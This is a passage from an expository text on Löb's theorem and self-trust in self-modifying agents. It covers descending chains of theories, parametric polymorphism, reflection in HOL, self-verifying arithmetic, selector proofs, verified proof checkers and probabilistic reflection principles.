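2. If Eₙ₊₁ proved ¬C, then ¬C would be true, by reflection. But C is an axiom of Eₙ + C, so Eₙ + C proves that Eₙ₊₁ does not prove ¬C.
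3. Eₙ + C therefore proves that Eₙ₊₁ + C is consistent.

This time PA can prove that the argument works for every n, because C is an axiom of each theory. The theories E₀ + C, E₁ + C and so on therefore form the kind of list that must be inconsistent. If Eₙ + C is inconsistent, then Eₙ proves ¬C.

If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians assume, E₀ is therefore consistent but not sound, like PA + ¬Con(PA).

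A false theorem of this kind could lead an agent to act badly. For example, the agent could prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will stop, and postpone a task until it does. The procrastination paradox also returns, because an agent that uses Eₙ trusts its successor's proofs in Eₙ₊₁ enough to leave pressing the button to that successor, and every successor does the same. Fallenstein and Soares note that versions of this paradox have caused problems for two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

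Choosing a better condition than ψ(n) would not remove this drawback. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A theory is 2-consistent if it remains consistent when any true Π2 sentence is added.

For extensions of PA, the proof goes as follows. Let P be the sentence "there is such a list", and reason in PA + P:

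1. The first theory on the list, L₀, proves that the second, L₁, is 2-consistent.
2. Each theory from L₁ onwards proves that the next one is 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 sentence, because it says that for every n there is a certain proof.
3. L₀ is 2-consistent, so adding this sentence to L₀ gives a consistent theory.
4. That theory proves P, because it proves that the list starting from L₁ has all the required properties. PA + P is therefore consistent.

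PA + P again proves its own consistency, so PA refutes P. The argument fails for 1-consistency, because adding a true Π2 sentence to a 1-consistent theory might make it inconsistent. In fact, there is a program that lists an infinite sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent.

Uniform reflection for a theory implies that it is 2-consistent. If any theory on a list with full uniform reflection were 2-consistent, all the later ones would be too. The theorem rules this out, so every theory on such a list has a false theorem. Łełyk and Walsh found lists of 2-consistent theories that avoid this, but they describe the theories using conditions that no program can check in general, so an agent could not use them in the same way.

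### Trusting successors only about some goals

An agent can avoid false theorems by trusting its successor less. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a list that she developed with Paul Christiano. Each theory has one extra axiom:

Fₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Fₙ₊₁ is consistent).

The argument for E₀ also shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. The extra axiom of Fₙ is then true, because Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Fₙ is sound.

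An agent that reasons in Fₙ can trust the Π1 sentences that Fₙ₊₁ proves, since a consistent theory proves no false ones. This is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world" if the world is computable. The goal is that the world still exists at every time t, and a finite calculation can check each t.

Fallenstein and Soares extended this to their agents that compare an action's expected utility with that of a default, discounting the value of later events so that the total is finite. The comparison involves infinite sums, but it is equivalent to a Π1 sentence:

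For all times s and t, the action's utility up to s, plus the most it could gain after s, is at least the default's utility up to t.

If the utilities and discount factors are computable fractions with a computable total, a program can check each pair of times. An agent that uses Fₙ can therefore trust a successor's proof in Fₙ₊₁ that an action is at least as good as the default. If waiting means nobody ever presses the button, the agent cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing it, because these theories are sound.

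Without discounting, the goal "someone eventually presses the button" is not a Π1 sentence, so an agent using Fₙ does not trust its successor's proofs about goals like this.

The theories become weaker along the list, since Fₙ proves everything that Fₙ₊₁ proves and also that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. But the loss is limited. Every Fₙ₊₁ includes PA, so every Fₙ proves Con(PA). Every Fₙ₊₁ therefore proves Con(PA), so every Fₙ proves Con(PA₁), and so on through all the finite stages. Fallenstein adds that the theories' strength, measured by ordinals, must stop falling at some point, because no sequence of ordinals descends forever. She conjectured that all the theories have the same ordinal as PA. None of them proves Goodstein's theorem, because their extra axioms are true Π1 sentences.

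The list does not have to depend on ZFC. Fallenstein points out that ψ(n) could instead be the statement that n does not code a contradiction in F₀. Anyone who accepts that PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on are all consistent can then conclude that every Fₙ is consistent.

### One theory with an adjustable limit

Fallenstein also proposed parametric polymorphism, in which parent and child use exactly the same theory. Add to PA a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified natural number. The new theory, K, has an extra axiom for every formula φ(x):

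If κ > 0, then for every x, if K proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

K trusts its own proofs, but at the cost of lowering κ by one. Its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for, as one can show by induction:

- **κ = 0.** The extra axioms say nothing, because κ > 0 is false. They are therefore true, and so are all the theorems.
- **From k to k + 1.** Suppose all the theorems of K are true when κ is k. Now let κ be k + 1. The extra axioms say that if K proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with k in place of κ. This is what we have just supposed, so the extra axioms are true, and so are all the theorems.

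K avoids Löb's theorem because it cannot prove κ > 0. Taking a contradiction for φ gives "if κ > 0, then K is consistent", so if K could prove κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency. Replacing κ by 0 throughout a proof in K turns it into a proof in PA, so K and PA prove the same sentences among those that do not mention κ.

To use K, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ. Let Safe(b, k) mean "if b happens, nothing goes wrong for k steps, starting with b". The parent performs b only after proving Safe(b, κ) in K, and the child follows the same rule. Suppose that building the child takes one harmless step and that the child acts on the next step. The parent reasons in K:

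1. If the child performs c, then K proves Safe(c, κ).
2. If κ > 0, then Safe(c, κ − 1), by the extra axiom.
3. The step of building the child is harmless, and so are the κ − 1 steps that follow. That makes κ safe steps in all.
4. If κ = 0, there are no steps to consider.
5. Building the child is therefore safe for κ steps.

The child can use the same argument to approve a successor of its own, so the chain has no end. According to a comment on the post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind can always build another, and no later agent will discover that κ is too small for the chain to continue, because these agents never discover anything about κ.

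But none of the agents can prove that building a child is safe forever. People can see that it is, because the induction shows that the theorem "safe for κ steps" is true for every value of κ. K cannot generalize from κ to every k. If it could, it could turn "if κ > 0, then K is consistent" into "for every k > 0, K is consistent", which implies that K is consistent. The agents cannot even use the argument to guarantee a thousand safe steps, since K does not prove that κ is at least 1,000.

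The method is also better suited to preventing something than to bringing it about. When κ is 0, "nothing goes wrong for κ steps" is automatically true, but "the button gets pressed within κ steps" is false, so K cannot prove the second statement.

### An implementation in a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a proof assistant that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). HOL allows general statements about sets and functions as well as about individual objects.

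They started from a description of HOL inside HOL and an earlier proof that whatever this inner version proves is true in all its models. They then built a model in which inner sentences mean the same as the corresponding outer ones. If the inner version proves φ, then φ is true in this model, so the corresponding outer sentence is true. The program that constructs these arguments has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs.

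HOL cannot prove that this model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller ones by forming the set of all subsets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The inner proof cannot use the same assumption, so their first reflection principle works only once.

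As an example of repeated use, Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Its designers could keep the part that checks updates fixed, so that they have to verify it only once. The computer scientist Nada Amin describes such a design, where language models propose changes along with proofs, and people have to trust only a small proof checker. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to allow updates that change the checker too.

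Let Safe(t, v) mean "system v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". Let I(t) mean "there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before". The initial system, v₀, installs an update v only if HOL proves:

For every t, if I(t), then Safe(t, v).

By Fallenstein and Kumar's main reflection principle, if HOL proves that I(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t, then I(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. The assumption is now stronger by one cardinal. But v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if it is safe before its first update and everything it installs is safe for t updates. So I(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀). This has the same form as the condition for an update because the extra cardinal matches the extra update, so later versions can repeat the argument.

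In this method, t takes the place of κ, and the cardinals allow reasoning about every t. Concluding that the initial system is safe for any number of updates still requires assuming I(t) for every t. That assumption follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption that set theorists quite often make.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the project was partly meant to find the engineering difficulties, since theory alone might give a misleading impression of them. The most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one symbol apply to many types of object. The program has to find each version of a symbol that a sentence uses and give it the right meaning in the model.

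Fallenstein and Kumar next aimed to build simple agents that reason in this way. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Kumar about the attempt, which used a simulated environment called Botworld. Kumar called proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection "a massive undertaking". He said the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype agent would require.

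### How the repairs compare

All the approaches in the table let a parent reason about a child without predicting exactly what the child will do. The first is the original model's chain of weaker successors.

| Approach | All theorems true | Strength along the chain | Chain can continue forever | Same standard for successors and other actions | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker theory for each successor | Yes | Falls until it reaches PA | No | Yes | Any |
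| Self-referential rule, with a sound theory | Yes | Constant | Yes | No | None guaranteed |
| Descending list with full trust (Eₙ) | No | Falls, but always includes every finite stage of uniform reflection | Yes | Yes | Any, but proofs may be misleading |
| Descending list with trust in consistency (Fₙ) | Yes | Falls, but always includes every finite consistency stage | Yes | Yes | Π1 goals |
| Parametric polymorphism (K) | Yes, for every κ | Constant | Yes | Yes | Goals limited to κ steps |

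The list Fₙ seems the best of these for an agent whose main task is to avoid a disaster, because it needs no artificial limit and has no false theorems. Parametric polymorphism never changes the theory, but its guarantee is harder to interpret.

The descending list with full trust does not secure reflectively coherent trust, contrary to one claim about it. Weaver proved that no such theory can have this kind of trust, and the proof applies to every Eₙ. If Eₙ proves "for every x, Eₙ₊₁ proves φ(x)", it can conclude "for every x, φ(x)", but this inference concerns its successor's proofs, not its own.

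### Later work on tiling agents

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists several later attempts. The 2014 post on transfinite parametric polymorphism used ordinals in place of the numbers that κ stands for, but its author later found an error in that version. A very early draft from 2015 considered paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Two posts from 2018 considered using probabilities, and one explained why this was hard.

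Abram Demski, who gave a series of lectures on tiling agents in 2025, has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks probabilistic results may be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system, and show that its successors keep them, than require a separate proof for every action. Another researcher suggested that it might be easier to leave the top level of a learning system fixed and let only the rest improve. Demski replied that without understanding the algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

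Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem with a lemma due to James Payor:

If T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof is short:

1. T ⊢ φ → (□φ → φ), by ordinary logic.
2. T ⊢ □φ → □(□φ → φ), by D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □φ → φ, from line 2 and the hypothesis.
4. T ⊢ □(□φ → φ), by D1.
5. T ⊢ φ, from line 4 and the hypothesis.

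Unlike Löb's proof, this proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3. An agent could apply the lemma by cooperating when it can prove that "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". If φ is "everyone cooperates" and all the agents follow this rule, the lemma's hypothesis holds, so they all cooperate. Payor published a small result on tiling in May 2025.

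## Systems that verify part of their own soundness

No consistent theory T of PA's strength can prove its own consistency statement, Con(T), if that statement is built from a provability formula that satisfies D1 to D3. Some kind of self-verification is possible with a weaker theory, a different formula or a different form of statement. An inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency, so such a proof is useful only if it gives someone who doubts the theory a reason to trust it.

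### Theories that cannot prove that products exist

If a sentence S is equivalent to the consistency of PA + S, adding S to PA produces an inconsistent theory. Dan Willard found theories weak enough to include an axiom of this kind without contradiction. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, describes theories with symbols for addition and doubling but none for multiplication. They can express "x times y is z" using division, but they cannot prove that any two numbers have a product.

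Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with n + 2 binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with 2ⁿ + 1 digits. With squaring, a short proof can establish that a number exists with enough digits to encode the whole proof. Willard's informal explanation is that Gödel's argument needs such numbers, and addition alone does not produce them fast enough.

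Willard also had to restrict the kind of proof that the self-referring axiom covers. A tableau proof of φ starts from "not φ" and breaks it and the axioms into simpler parts until every branch contains a contradiction. This method yields the same theorems as ordinary proofs but has no modus ponens, so its proofs can be much longer. Let W be Willard's theory based on PA. Its self-referring axiom states that no two tableau proofs in W establish a Π1 sentence and its negation.

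W cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens. Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed that even a theory that proves only that every number has a successor, along with the usual laws for sums and products, cannot do this. Some of Willard's other theories can, but they do not prove that every number has a successor.

A change to the proof rules can make the self-referring axiom fail even if it adds no theorems. Suppose tableau proofs may use "φ or not φ" as an axiom for every φ. One can then combine a proof of φ with a proof of "if φ then ψ" to get a proof of ψ that is only slightly longer than the two together, as with modus ponens. If the self-referring axiom also covers these shorter proofs, the theory becomes inconsistent.

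W still proves all of PA's Π1 theorems, translated into its own language, because it has the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" for each Π1 sentence φ. Taking 0 = 1 for φ, it also proves Con(PA). Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, argues that such theories have practical value. He says that engineers do not need short proofs that numbers as large as 2^(2^100) exist, but that a reasoner needs some knowledge of its own consistency to explain why its reasoning is worth studying.

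W's statement of its own consistency is an axiom, so it is not evidence that W is consistent. As Stephen Kleene observed, one can add such an axiom to any theory, including one that becomes inconsistent as a result. The reason to believe that W is consistent is Willard's proof, which assumes that PA's axioms are true. The proof therefore gives someone who doubts PA no reason to trust W.

### Changing what counts as a proof

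PA can prove a "consistency" statement if one changes the formula for provability. Grobner (2026) gives a deliberately simple example in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. A sentence is "provable*" if PA proves it and it is not 0 = 1. PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*.

Rosser's idea gives a subtler version, in which a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, this condition doesn't change which sentences are provable. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code k, so a proof of 0 = 1 with a code above k does not count. PA can also prove, for each of the finitely many codes below k, that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. PA therefore proves that no proof of 0 = 1 counts.

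This statement would probably be true even if PA were inconsistent, because the shortest proof of a contradiction would almost certainly be much longer than a proof of 0 ≠ 1, and so would not make the statement false.

In 1960, Feferman instead changed the description of the axioms. In his version, an axiom of PA counts only if it is consistent with all the axioms that have smaller codes. If PA is consistent, every axiom counts. PA can also prove that the axioms that count are consistent with one another, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the one with the largest code would count only if no such contradiction existed.

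If PA were inconsistent, Feferman's description would leave out the axioms from the first conflict onwards, and the remaining ones would still be consistent. The theorem is therefore true whether or not PA is consistent. A proof-checking program could not use this description, because to decide whether to include an axiom, it would have to determine whether a set of axioms is consistent.

Neither Rosser's formula nor Feferman's satisfies all of D1 to D3. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen questioned whether a provability formula has to satisfy them, and argued that Gödel's theorem had not defeated Hilbert's programme. Chow (2019) recalls in *Forward* that this argument relied heavily on Rosser's formulas, and says he was not convinced. Whatever the right conditions are, a statement that would hold even if PA proved 0 = 1 gives no reason to trust PA.

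### Ruling out contradictions up to a given length

PA could prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction by checking every string up to that length, but there are far too many strings. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols.

Pudlák found a much shorter method in the 1980s. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but for each k it can define truth for sentences with at most k alternations of "every" and "some". A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so one such definition covers them all. PA can then show that the axioms in the proof are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. The length of the whole argument is bounded by a polynomial in n (Freund 2019, *Provability of Consistency*). Friedman and Pudlák proved that it needs at least n^ε symbols.

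Pudlák conjectured that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of this kind for considerably stronger theories. If he is right, PA could still rule out short contradictions in any such theory that is consistent, but only with much longer proofs.

Searching all strings of up to n symbols would give evidence about short proofs even to someone who distrusted PA, but the search is practical only for very small n. Pudlák's method instead uses PA's own induction axioms, applied to formulas at least as complex as those in the proofs being checked. It would therefore convince only someone who already accepts those axioms, and it doesn't cover proofs longer than n symbols.

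### One method for all proofs

Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency after all. For Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, the consistency of PA is an infinite series of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. To prove the series, one needs a program s that produces a proof of each statement, and a proof that s always works:

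PA ⊢ for every x, s(x) codes a proof in PA of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

He calls this a selector proof. Given the derivation coded by x, his program selects a truth definition that covers its formulas, then uses it to prove that every line is true. No single truth definition covers all derivations, so the separate proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(PA).

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, makes this precise with a lemma by Elijah Gadsby. If all the proofs that s produces used the same finite set of PA's axioms, PA would prove Con(PA). Gödel's theorem therefore rules out only selector proofs of that kind.

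Artemov points out that mathematicians already accept similar proofs. To prove that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a method that finds the product's coefficients for any given pair and proves the resulting equation.

Artemov also argues that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than that PA is consistent. PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, but also of some structures with extra, infinitely large elements. In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because an infinite element satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1. That element doesn't code a real proof, since proofs are finite. Artemov concludes in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) that only the series expresses consistency correctly.

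The same could be said of every Π1 sentence that PA leaves undecided. Mathematicians mean such sentences to be about the natural numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Artemov's standard also implies that PA proves Goodstein's theorem, because PA has a uniform method for proving each case. He accepts this, but it shows that he uses "PA proves" in a broader sense than logicians normally do.

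Scholars also disagree about what Hilbert wanted. Hilbert described a consistency proof as an operation on derivations together with a proof that the operation always succeeds, which resembles a selector proof. But Freund argues that Hilbert wanted a consistency proof to guarantee that any Π1 sentence proved by strong methods is true. Con(PA) implies this in general, while the series does not. Hilbert also wanted to prove consistency in a theory weaker than PA, and Gödel's theorem is an obstacle to that however one expresses consistency.

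In his reply to *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov called these points "mathematically correct, but not quite relevant", because he was concerned with Hilbert's notion of consistency. He has since acknowledged that proving the consistency of ZF set theory in PA remains out of reach. His proof therefore fits Hilbert's description of the method better than it fits the aim Freund describes.

### What a selector proof establishes

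A much easier selector uses Weaver's argument against theories that generalise from their own proofs. It checks by calculation whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1 and, if x does, derives the required statement from that contradiction. PA can prove that this always works.

Artemov rejects this selector as artificial. He requires an ordinary mathematical argument for consistency, which the formal proof then reproduces. Grobner's definition instead requires the selector to find the finitely many axioms that a derivation uses and obtain a proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner shows that ZF has such a selector proof, as does every theory in PA's language that extends PA and has a computable set of axioms.

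Grobner's theorem does not require the theory to be consistent. It applies to PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency, and even to PA + (0 = 1). A doubter therefore cannot tell consistent theories from inconsistent ones by whether a selector proof exists. The ordinary argument that Artemov also requires does not help, because it assumes the axioms being doubted.

In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) shows that T has a selector proof that W is consistent if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T, this conditional is trivially provable.

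The result is more informative when the theory giving the proof differs from the theory being proved consistent. PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency. But Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used a selector to show that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent after adding slow consistency, a statement weaker than Con(PA) that PA still does not prove.

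Artemov thinks his result also removes a logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The result does not remove the Löbian obstacle, because a selector proof would show only that the agent's theory proves each of the child's possible responses safe. The agent would still need reflection to conclude that all the responses are safe.

### A system that proves all its theorems assertible

Weaver looked for a single general statement that a system could prove about all its theorems, weaker than the claim that they are true. He added the predicate "assertible" to a theory S, meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The new system, S⁺, can infer "A is assertible" from A. If A(n) is assertible for every n, S⁺ can also infer that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

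S⁺ has no general principle that assertible sentences are true. Weaver considers that principle circular, since it would vouch for every proof, including proofs that use it. The principle would also lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible":

1. Suppose L. Then L is assertible, but L says that it is not. So L is false.
2. If assertible sentences were always true, L could not be assertible, because it is false.
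3. But that is what L says, so L would be true.

Without the principle, the argument stops at the first line. Weaver also has to give up "A or not A" for sentences about assertibility, because otherwise S⁺ would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

A final axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. S⁺ can then prove, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible, because the axioms are assertible and modus ponens leads only from assertible sentences to assertible sentences. S⁺ also proves, for every g, that it can prove "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S⁺". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and so is the general statement, Con(S⁺).

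S⁺ can prove that all its theorems are assertible even when S is unsound, so this result cannot show a doubter whether S is sound. If S is PA + ¬Con(PA), for example, S⁺ proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and therefore that 0 = 1 is one of its own theorems and is assertible. Weaver proved, however, that if S is sound, S⁺ never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible.

Weaver mainly wanted to let machines act on what they know they can prove. He proposed that whenever a machine may act on A, it may also act on "A is assertible". This handles all four of his cases of trust. If a machine proves that every A(n) is provable, it can infer that every A(n) is assertible. From this it can infer that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible, and act on that. The machine can do this without having proved "for every n, A(n)", because its designers decided that assertibility was enough.

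Weaver also constructed an endless chain of agents that all use the same system. Each agent acts on a proof that its goal is assertible to some unspecified degree (assertible, assertibly assertible, and so on). The required degree falls by one with each successor, much as κ does in parametric polymorphism. Weaver called the solution nonstandard and doubted that a standard one was possible.

### Verified proof checkers

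A proof assistant relies on a small program, called its kernel, to check every step of a proof. The kernel could have a bug, or the rules it is meant to follow could be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own rules consistent, but not from proving that its kernel follows those rules.

John Harrison's *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006) models the kernel of the theorem prover HOL Light, about 400 lines of code, without its rules for definitions. The paper shows that HOL Light can prove that a version of its logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent. To prove the full logic consistent, HOL Light needs an extra axiom that provides a larger infinite collection than it can otherwise construct.

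Jared Davis's Milawa starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it with more powerful ones. Before each replacement, it must prove that anything the new checker accepts also has a proof that the original would accept. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because Milawa only has to prove that the new checker adds no theorems, not that its theorems are true. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its machine code follows that logic. They had to trust HOL4 and a formal model of the processor.

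*Candle* (2022), by Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, describes a version of HOL Light that its developers verified in HOL4 down to the machine code. The proof assumes that there is a universe of sets large enough to give a model of HOL, which HOL4 cannot prove. It also relies on HOL4 and a model of the hardware. The proof gives good reason to worry less about programming errors, but not about the logic itself, because HOL4 and HOL Light have essentially the same logic and a contradiction in one would affect both.

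The MetaRocq project applies the same approach to Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Users had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq's kernel. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for most of Rocq's core language. They assumed as an axiom that every computation the language allows eventually stops. This axiom implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove the axiom unless its logic is inconsistent.

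Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and takes 20% to 50% longer than the standard kernel. At that point, Carneiro had completed only the first parts of a proof that the checker is correct. His earlier argument for the consistency of Lean's rules assumes ZFC plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

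## Self-trust expressed in probabilities

Mathematicians rarely try to prove that their own reasoning is sound, yet they expect most of their future conclusions to be true. They can trust themselves because they don't demand certainty. A reasoner that assigned probabilities to mathematical sentences might trust itself in the same way.

### Replacing proof with high probability

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory proves "if I prove φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, replace proof with strong belief:

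Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Here Pr_now and Pr_later are the probabilities that a reasoner assigns today and at some later time, and the bar means "given that". For example, with p = 0.95, if the reasoner learned today that it would later give φ a probability above 95%, it would give φ at least 95% today.

A weaker requirement is that the reasoner's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Suppose it gives φ 50% today, and expects to work out whether φ is true and then give φ 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. The average is still 50%, so the requirement is met even though the reasoner has good reason to distrust its later self. The condition above rules this case out.

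However, the condition fails for some sentences about the reasoner's own later probabilities. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ equivalent to "Pr_later(χ) < p". If the reasoner learns that Pr_later(χ) is above p, it can infer that χ is false and should give it probability 0, although the condition requires at least p.

Exact knowledge of one's current probabilities causes trouble too. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that if φ has probability 1, then the sentence "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. Adding this to a modest theory of probability makes the theory inconsistent. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1":

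1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the principle, "λ has probability 1" has probability 1. That sentence implies ¬λ, so ¬λ has probability 1 as well, which is impossible.
2. So λ does not have probability 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ.
3. The theory gives probability 1 to whatever it proves, so λ has probability 1, which contradicts line 2.

In this theory, "has probability 1" satisfies D1 to D3, and the laws of probability imply that ⊥ does not have probability 1. The theory would therefore prove a kind of consistency statement for itself, which the argument for the second incompleteness theorem rules out if the theory is consistent.

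### A reflection principle for open intervals

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that giving up a little precision removes the contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth. The language can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

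Let Pr(φ) be the probability actually assigned to φ, and let P be a symbol in the language that is meant to describe Pr. The assignment must be coherent, which means that theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and Pr(φ) = Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ). The reflection principle is that for every sentence φ, including those that contain P, and all fractions a and b:

If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

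For example, if Pr(φ) is 0.7, then "P(⌜φ⌝) is between 0.69 and 0.71" has probability 1, and so does "P(⌜φ⌝) is between 0.6999 and 0.7001". But "P(⌜φ⌝) is exactly 0.7" may have a lower probability. The principle also implies a form of self-trust:

If Pr(a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b.

If the assignment gives any positive probability to the claim that P(⌜φ⌝) lies in a closed interval (one that includes its endpoints), then Pr(φ) lies in that interval.

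*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, illustrates the principle with a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3":

1. If Pr(G) were below 0.3, then "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3" would have probability 1. That is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) would be 1.
2. If Pr(G) were above 0.3, then "P(⌜G⌝) > 0.3" would have probability 1. That implies ¬G, so Pr(G) would be 0.
3. Pr(G) is therefore exactly 0.3.

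The assignment then gives probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001". It gives probability 0.3 to the claim that P(⌜G⌝) is slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to its negation. Seen from outside, Pr(G) is not below 0.3, but the assignment cannot incorporate this fact, because that would require exact information about its own value for G.

A more common approach leaves some such sentences without a definite status. *How to express self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) develops a theory of this kind, in which it may be undetermined whether a sentence's probability is above 0 or below 1. Christiano and his co-authors had objected to the corresponding approach to truth because it doesn't limit how many sentences remain undefined, and many of them are useful statements rather than deliberate paradoxes.

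### Why a suitable assignment exists

The existence proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns functions that map each point to a set of points:

1. Take any coherent assignment Pr, and list all the true statements of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b".
2. Replace Pr with the symbol P in each of these statements, and consider all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on the resulting list.
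3. This maps each assignment to a set of assignments. Kakutani's theorem implies that some assignment belongs to its own set, and that assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's theorem requires a kind of continuity, which is why the intervals must be open. For the sentence G, the new value of Pr(G) must be 1 if the current value is below 0.3, and 0 if it is above 0.3. With exact self-knowledge, the new value at 0.3 would also have to be 0, so no value would map to itself. With open intervals, any new value from 0 to 1 is allowed at 0.3, so 0.3 can map to itself.

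The proof gives no way to compute the assignment, and no program could compute one even to within 0.1. Such a program would provide a test that outputs "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the test outputs 'no' for D". If the test outputs "yes", T can verify this and refute D, so the output should have been "no". If it outputs "no", T can verify this and prove D, so the output should have been "yes".

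Yudkowsky therefore did not regard the Löbian obstacle as solved. He wanted a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent that used it to modify itself.

### Where Löb's argument stops

If the assignment also gives probability 1 to the coherence of P, as some do, it gives probability 1 to "P(⌜⊥⌝) is 0". It therefore gives probability 1 to "if P(⌜⊥⌝) > 0.9, then ⊥", since its condition is false. A direct analogue of Löb's theorem would then imply that ⊥ has probability 1, so no such analogue can hold for high probability.

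Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, found the step at which the usual proof breaks down. For any sentence θ, let L be equivalent to "if P(⌜L⌝) > 0, then P(⌜θ⌝) = 1":

1. Suppose Pr(L) > 0. By reflection, "P(⌜L⌝) > 0" has probability 1.
2. Together with L, this implies P(⌜θ⌝) = 1. So "P(⌜θ⌝) = 1" has positive probability.
3. By the self-trust form of the principle, Pr(θ) is therefore 1.

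So if Pr(L) > 0, then Pr(θ) = 1. L expresses this same conditional with P in place of Pr. In Löb's original proof, T could now prove L, and θ would follow. The probabilistic argument would instead need to give L probability 1. Reflection does not justify this step, because it applies only to open intervals and L amounts to a claim about exact values, "P(⌜L⌝) is 0 or P(⌜θ⌝) is 1". If θ does not have probability 1, L has probability 0, even though L correctly describes the assignment.

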